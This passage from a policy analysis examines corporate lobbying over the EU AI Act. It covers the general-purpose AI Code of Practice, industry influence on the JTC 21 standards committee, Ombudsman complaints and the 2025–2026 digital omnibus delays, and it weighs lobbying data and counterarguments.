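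The final Code also requires outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find anyone qualified. The Act lets providers do this evaluation themselves, so the industry's complaint that the drafters went beyond the law has some force here, though the companies failed to get their way.

According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thought that "model providers obtained important concessions" but that lawmakers had secured important provisions on copyright and fundamental rights. Chairs Bengio and Nuria Oliver had defended the Code at the first draft, arguing that it would make providers, most of them non-European, follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they were uniquely placed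 to address.

The drafters faced other pressures besides lobbying. The European Parliament's research service noted that EU policy had moved towards cutting red tape since the Act's adoption (EPRS, 2025). The US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code.

### Signatures and enforcement

Signing the Code was voluntary, which gave the companies their strongest leverage. A civil society participant told the Observatory and LobbyControl that the Code would be "a joke" without the big providers, so the drafters had to concede enough to get them to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, still arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

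Meta must nevertheless obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them only since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Green lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman that the Code excuses providers who lack data on energy use, although the Act requires them to document it, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*. In October 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the energy consumption of general-purpose models and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy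 consumption data* (2026).

### How JTC 21 writes standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their members are Europe's national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. EU standards of this kind used to deal with matters such as the flammability of toys. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well.

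Experts draft the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each delegation follows a position that its national standards body has agreed with its members in a "mirror committee". Four EU-funded organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, can take part but have no vote. After a public consultation and a final vote, the Commission assesses the standard. Companies get the presumption of compliance only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Parliament and the member states can still object.

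A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, said in the Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that Google can send people to several national committees, while a small German company can send someone only to the German one. Companies with an internal policy on a subject such as data quality can also offer it as a first draft, which others then have to argue against.

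A more basic objection to this way of making rules is that standards are unlikely to settle the difficult legal and political questions in the Act's requirements, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded. Developers can follow a standard to look for bias in a dataset, but someone still has to decide how much bias is too much. Shrishak warned that a company could carry out every required step and still sell a system that harms people.

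### Counting the committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members, so the Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people who were clearly described as members in others' posts, and found a few more through online sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

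The Observatory could not confirm everyone's membership. It also missed many people, since the Commission said the committee had more than 200 members. It saw no reason to expect bias in who mentioned the committee online, but consultants who sell advice on AI standards have an obvious reason to advertise that they help write those standards.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025), the European Commission at first acknowledged that industry had a majority and defended this as natural for highly technical work. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, however, it cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed between the two replies. The survey and the Observatory's count may also classify people differently. For example,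 a self-employed consultant could be an independent in the survey but part of industry in the Observatory's count. Outsiders can't check because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

By the Observatory's own figures, industry had a majority but Big Tech did not. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and fewer than a quarter, about 13 of the 143 people, worked for American ones. Vranken's statement that Big Tech was "effectively setting its own rules" therefore depends on how much influence those people had.

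This part of the study relies on interviews. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to voice very similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen experts from the same company, representing different countries, defend each other's comments. Other sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. This is hard to check because consultants don't have to declare their clients. The Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although delegation heads have to present the position agreed in their country.

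In the best-documented dispute, American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as the basis for quality management under the Act, according to an expert who sat on both committees. The standard, which a Microsoft employee had edited, treats risk as risk to the organisation, and the expert said this would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. JTC 21 decided to go through the text line by line instead of adopting it whole, and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. The dispute still held up work on quality management for more than a year.

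Other groups hold some of the positions of influence. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations without a vote, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The Observatory itself argues that working group leaders in the international committee have significant power because they determine when there is consensus.

### Secrecy and delay

The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to adopt rules like those for its expert groups, the subject of Haar's first project at the Observatory. Experts' affiliations and meeting minutes would become public, and consultants would have to name their clients. The Commission had claimed that it wasn't responsible for how the standards bodies worked. When Anjinho opened an inquiry that September, she said this claim was hard to reconcile with recent case law, according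 to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The EU's Court of Justice had held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

The Commission then accepted that it had to monitor the work and said seven of its officials were registered as observers. But it rejected the expert-group rules, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. That is a fair objection to the ban, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who employs each expert. The Commission said only that it would have to assess how such disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model.

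CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules keep working documents within the bodies involved, but that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group, the public consultation on each draft, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which has about 500 subscribers. Readers cannot learn from any of these whom a given expert works for.

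Anjinho closed the Observatory's formal complaint on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to bring in more civil society groups. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how, which gave some support to the Observatory's main demand.

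The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them in 2025, and a Dutch regulator warned in late 2024 that time was running out, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope and level of detail. A year later it still had not cited any harmonised standards for the Act. The Act lets it write its own "common specifications" instead, but it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gap. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the work to keep it at the international level, but they offered no proof. The delay gave the Commission a reason to propose postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

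## Lobbying budgets and the loosening of the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus. An omnibus is a single proposal that amends several laws, and this one also covered the EU's privacy rules. In a 2025 postscript to *A Europe of Capital*, Haar had already listed AI and data privacy among eight omnibuses that the Commission had proposed or was preparing by late April of that year.

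### Haar's case against "simplification"

Haar argues in the postscript that the packages the Commission calls simplification are deregulation in disguise. His best evidence is a change in the Commission's language. In November 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible for simplification, assured Parliament that simplification "does not mean deregulation" and that the EU would keep its high social and environmental standards. Less than three months later, the Commission described simplification in its competitiveness strategy paper as a system "based on trust and incentives rather than detailed control".

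Haar traces the Commission's deregulation programme to business groups, which began pressing for it in the summer of 2022 as energy prices rose. In February 2024 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen met industry leaders privately at a BASF site in Antwerp. The organisers, led by the chemical industry's lobby group, had drawn up ten demands, including an overhaul of all relevant EU regulation. Haar writes that about a year later the Commission's strategy papers had met all ten, "some more literally than others". He also draws on Corporate Europe Observatory's *17 steps towards a deregulation* (2025), a guide to the measures the Commission was planning. Under one measure, experts check draft laws for harm to small businesses or to competitiveness, and the Commission can drop a draft that fails.

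"Deregulation" is a fair word for removing a protection, but less so for dropping a reporting requirement that duplicates one in another law. Haar doesn't estimate how much of the programme consists of removing such duplicates.

He also objects to the procedure. He told the People, Power, Politics Podcast that an omnibus lets the EU approve changes to several laws much faster than it could one by one. He complained about the missing impact assessments, and said the Commission was also skipping consultation with many of those concerned because officials were "hell-bent on deregulating as quickly as they can".

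In June 2026, 59 organisations signed an open letter objecting to new rules on how the Commission prepares laws, which they thought gave companies an advantage over the public. The digital-rights group epicenter.works published the letter as *A slide away from better regulation, not progress towards it* (2026). Michael Wimmer, the Commission's director for simplification, replied to Haar in the European Commission's *Reply to the open letter to President von der Leyen* (2026). He wrote that the Commission would prepare more impact assessments, because the new rules required them for targeted revisions of existing laws, which had usually gone without them under the old rules. He added that both omnibuses proposed since the change had included one. He also saw "some paradox" in the groups' demand for more assessments, since they had criticised the Commission for asking Parliament and the Council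 to assess their own substantial amendments.

This answer is reasonable for future laws, but the Commission announced the new rules in April 2026, five months after the digital omnibus. Wimmer's description of the old practice largely supports Haar's complaint about it. The new rules still allow exceptions for proposals too urgent for the usual procedure.

### Whom the Commission consulted

The programme draws on two new kinds of meeting. Each commissioner must hold at least two "implementation dialogues" a year, in which companies and other groups describe how EU rules work in practice. "Reality checks" are closed workshops where Commission staff ask the people who apply a law what obstacles they face.

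Haar has been trying to find out who attends the Commission's implementation dialogues. In a request titled *Stress testing and implementation dialogues*, he asked the Commission for a list of its meetings with lobby groups about the dialogues and about "stress testing", its term for reviewing existing laws. He received part of what he asked for, and in November 2025 the Commission also sent him its guidance on running the dialogues. In another request, *Summaries and participants lists from Implementation Dialogues*, he asked for the minutes and attendance lists of individual sessions, including one on demography that Commissioner Dubravka Šuica had hosted that month.

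The Observatory published a study of these contacts in April 2026. The Good Lobby (2026), a nonprofit that helps civil society groups follow the deregulation programme, summarised the findings and credited them to the Observatory without naming an author. The findings cover the whole programme, not only AI. In 2025, 84% of the meetings held by the 13 commissioners involved were with business and 7.8% with civil society. Business made up 71.1% of participants in the implementation dialogues and civil society 11.3%. Of 22 reality checks, seven were for business only and eight had no civil society participants.

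Some of this imbalance comes with the portfolios, since commissioners for industry and the economy meet many companies in any year. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) quotes a count by the news outlet Table.Media that covered the commissioners' cabinets more broadly. It found that companies and business associations had 69% of meetings in 2025 and NGOs 16%, a smaller gap than among the commissioners working on deregulation.

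For the digital omnibus itself, LobbyControl reports five reality checks with 138 attendees, of which 114 were companies and nine were civil society groups. Wimmer argues in their defence that such meetings gather first-hand information and supplement public consultations without replacing them. The European Commission's *Implementation Dialogues* adds that the Commission held 51 dialogues in 2025 with 1,049 participants from all 27 member states, including NGOs. It makes sense to ask companies what makes a law hard to follow, but job applicants rejected by a faulty hiring system also know something first-hand about whether the law works, and almost nobody at the five reality checks was there to speak for them.

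### What the technology industry spends

The technology industry was spending €97 million a year on EU lobbying in 2021, more than any other industry, according to *Big Tech dominates lobbying in Brussels*, a news article on the first count by the Observatory and LobbyControl. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reported that the two groups put the figure at €113 million in 2023 and at a record €151 million in October 2025, 56% more than in 2021.

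In June 2026 LobbyControl reported €73 million in lobbying spending by the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. This is much lower than earlier totals for the whole industry because it leaves out smaller spenders. The most comparable earlier figure is the €67 million in Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025), so spending by the biggest lobbyists has probably kept growing. Meta declares the most of any company, at least €10 million, followed among technology companies by Amazon with €9 million and Apple with €8 million.

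The researchers build these totals from the Transparency Register. Each company or association declares its yearly lobbying costs in a band, such as €500,000 to €599,999, and the researchers add up the bottom figure of every band, which makes the totals conservative. Organisations update their entries at different times of the year, so a total for "2026" mixes costs from different periods. The register is also voluntary, and nobody can fine an organisation for a false entry.

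Some entries are plainly wrong. The European Biogas Association declared a budget of less than €100,000, but also 12 full-time lobbyists and €156,000 in payments to outside consultants. LobbyControl thinks such under-reporting makes its total for all industries too low. Yet when the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff made corrections worth €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million was additions. The rest came from cutting or deleting inflated entries. Many inflated entries seem to come from obscure organisations with no office in Brussels, and the researchers removed 16 of these before calculating the 2026 total. The known under-reporting by well-established lobbies is small by comparison, though the register's staff don't check every entry.

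Companies declare one sum for all their EU lobbying, which is a larger problem for anyone studying the AI Act. Meta's €10 million also pays for its work on privacy, competition and online content. Spending, like the number of meetings, can also rise when an industry is losing, and the tech industry faced several new EU laws.

### Two changes to the AI Act

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, provides the best evidence of what the companies wanted. It compares the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers. Most of the AI Act papers it quotes are comments that companies and associations posted on a Commission website where anyone could comment. So the Commission did invite public views on the digital omnibus, regardless of the attendance at its workshops.

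The first change delayed the duties on high-risk AI systems. Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those on AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, a year later. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, asked the EU to wait until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards became available. DigitalEurope, another trade association, wanted 12 months from the publication of the standards. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole Act while reforming it.

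The Commission proposed to start the duties on listed uses, such as hiring, six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. For products, the duties would start 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. In the amending law of 2026, Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates but dropped the link to the standards.

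The industry therefore got a 16-month delay for the listed uses, but not the condition it had asked for. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027, companies will have to comply without them. Meta did not get the general pause it wanted either.

The Observatory and LobbyControl complain that the delay lets companies release risky systems "without any safeguards". This is an overstatement, because privacy and anti-discrimination law still apply to, for example, a system that screens job applicants. But those laws mostly help people after something goes wrong, whereas the AI Act requires a provider to look for the risks before it sells the system.

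The second change concerned the public database in which providers must register systems they have exempted from the high-risk rules. Dot Europe, an association whose members include the largest platforms, wanted to remove this duty where the provider had given concrete reasons for the exemption. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish all registration of AI systems. The Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2), which contains the duty, as Dot Europe had asked.

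The two groups wrote that the deletion would remove "any possibility of public oversight". Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. But an authority would have had to know that a system existed before it could request the documentation, and a journalist or a rejected applicant could not have requested it. Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register.

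### The case for loosening the rules

The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* records that the Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and five trade associations to respond to the January analysis. In their own submissions, DigitalEurope wanted the delay to give companies "sufficient time for adaptation", and Meta warned that without a pause the EU might fall behind in the global AI race.

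The argument about time is the stronger of the two. A company can't easily prepare for a requirement before its technical details exist, and most of the firms waiting for the standards weren't to blame for the delay. A large company can pay lawyers to guess what the final standard will require, but a small one often can't afford to. Enforcing the Act on time could therefore have favoured the companies that the Observatory wants to restrain. But the Act's main duties had been public since 2024, and a provider could begin testing its system and documenting what it does without a finished standard.

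The Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Google asked the EU to extend this to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and another of the Commission's proposed changes would extend it to systems outside the high-risk category. Google had a good argument, since it's hard to tell whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups differently without some data on ethnicity. The Observatory and LobbyControl reply that statistical corrections often fail to remove bias and give companies a pretext for collecting more sensitive data. Both points can be true, so the limits on such processing matter more than the permission itself.

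Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, made the broader case for lighter rules in a September 2024 report for the Commission. He warned that Europe was losing ground in technology and criticised its data protection rules and the AI Act as burdens on innovation. LobbyControl itself dates the turn against digital regulation to that report. The group notes that Meta organised an open letter called "EU needs AI" less than two weeks later, and that at least a third of the signatories worked for Meta, received its money or had a close partnership with it.

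### Influence or shared views

As with the Roundtable's wishes in the 1990s, a match between a lobbying paper and a proposal doesn't show that one led to the other. Many others also asked for a delay. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, and in July executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. The standards were also unfinished, so the Commission might well have proposed a delay even if no American company had asked for one.

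The US government was pushing in the same direction. According to LobbyControl, Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said in February 2025 that the company would seek President Trump's help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. In the podcast, Haar describes "double pressure" from European business groups and Washington. This combination makes the effect of the companies' own lobbying harder to isolate, although persuading Washington was part of that lobbying.

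The database registration requirement is a better test of lobbying influence, because few people outside the industry were asking the EU to remove it and the Commission proposed the exact deletion that Dot Europe wanted. This is the strongest sign of influence in the AI part of the January analysis. It also fits Haar's view that lobby groups are most powerful at the Commission, before Parliament and the governments can change a text, since the companies lost on registration once those bodies could.

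Some of the other matches are weaker. The analysis presents an August 2025 Google paper as a source of the proposed limits on people's right to see their own data. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting them refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes unrelated to data protection. On automated decisions, the two groups themselves concluded that insurers had mattered more than Big Tech, which counts in their favour because it complicates the case against Big Tech.

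They also found that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous term. The companies were looking for votes among them. But the far right won more seats in that election, and the earlier figure may be too low because Parliament has tightened its rules on declaring meetings.

Transparency International's EU office found much the same pattern of consultation in a different omnibus, on companies' duties to report on and prevent environmental and human rights harm (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026, *By invitation only*). In February 2025 the Commission held a closed roundtable in place of a public consultation. Of the 110 organisations on its list, at least two-thirds represented business and 13 were NGOs. The researchers needed 17 months to obtain the list. Small businesses were a main justification for the omnibus,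 yet they and their representatives had fewer than 4% of the meetings held by Dombrovskis, his cabinet and Parliament's lead negotiator, Jörgen Warborn. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the package.

Transparency International is also a campaigning group and relied on similar records, so its study has some of the same weaknesses as the Observatory's. But it does show that lopsided consultation wasn't limited to technology. The outcome favoured industry more than the one on AI registration did, because the final law covered fewer companies and removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

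Kergueno and colleagues also had a company's direct claim of credit, which is missing for the AI Act. ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable, later claimed that one of the laws had been "modified because of our advocacy", though a company may exaggerate its influence to impress shareholders. The closest equivalent in the January analysis is a court document in which Google boasted of "slowing down and delaying" an earlier privacy law.
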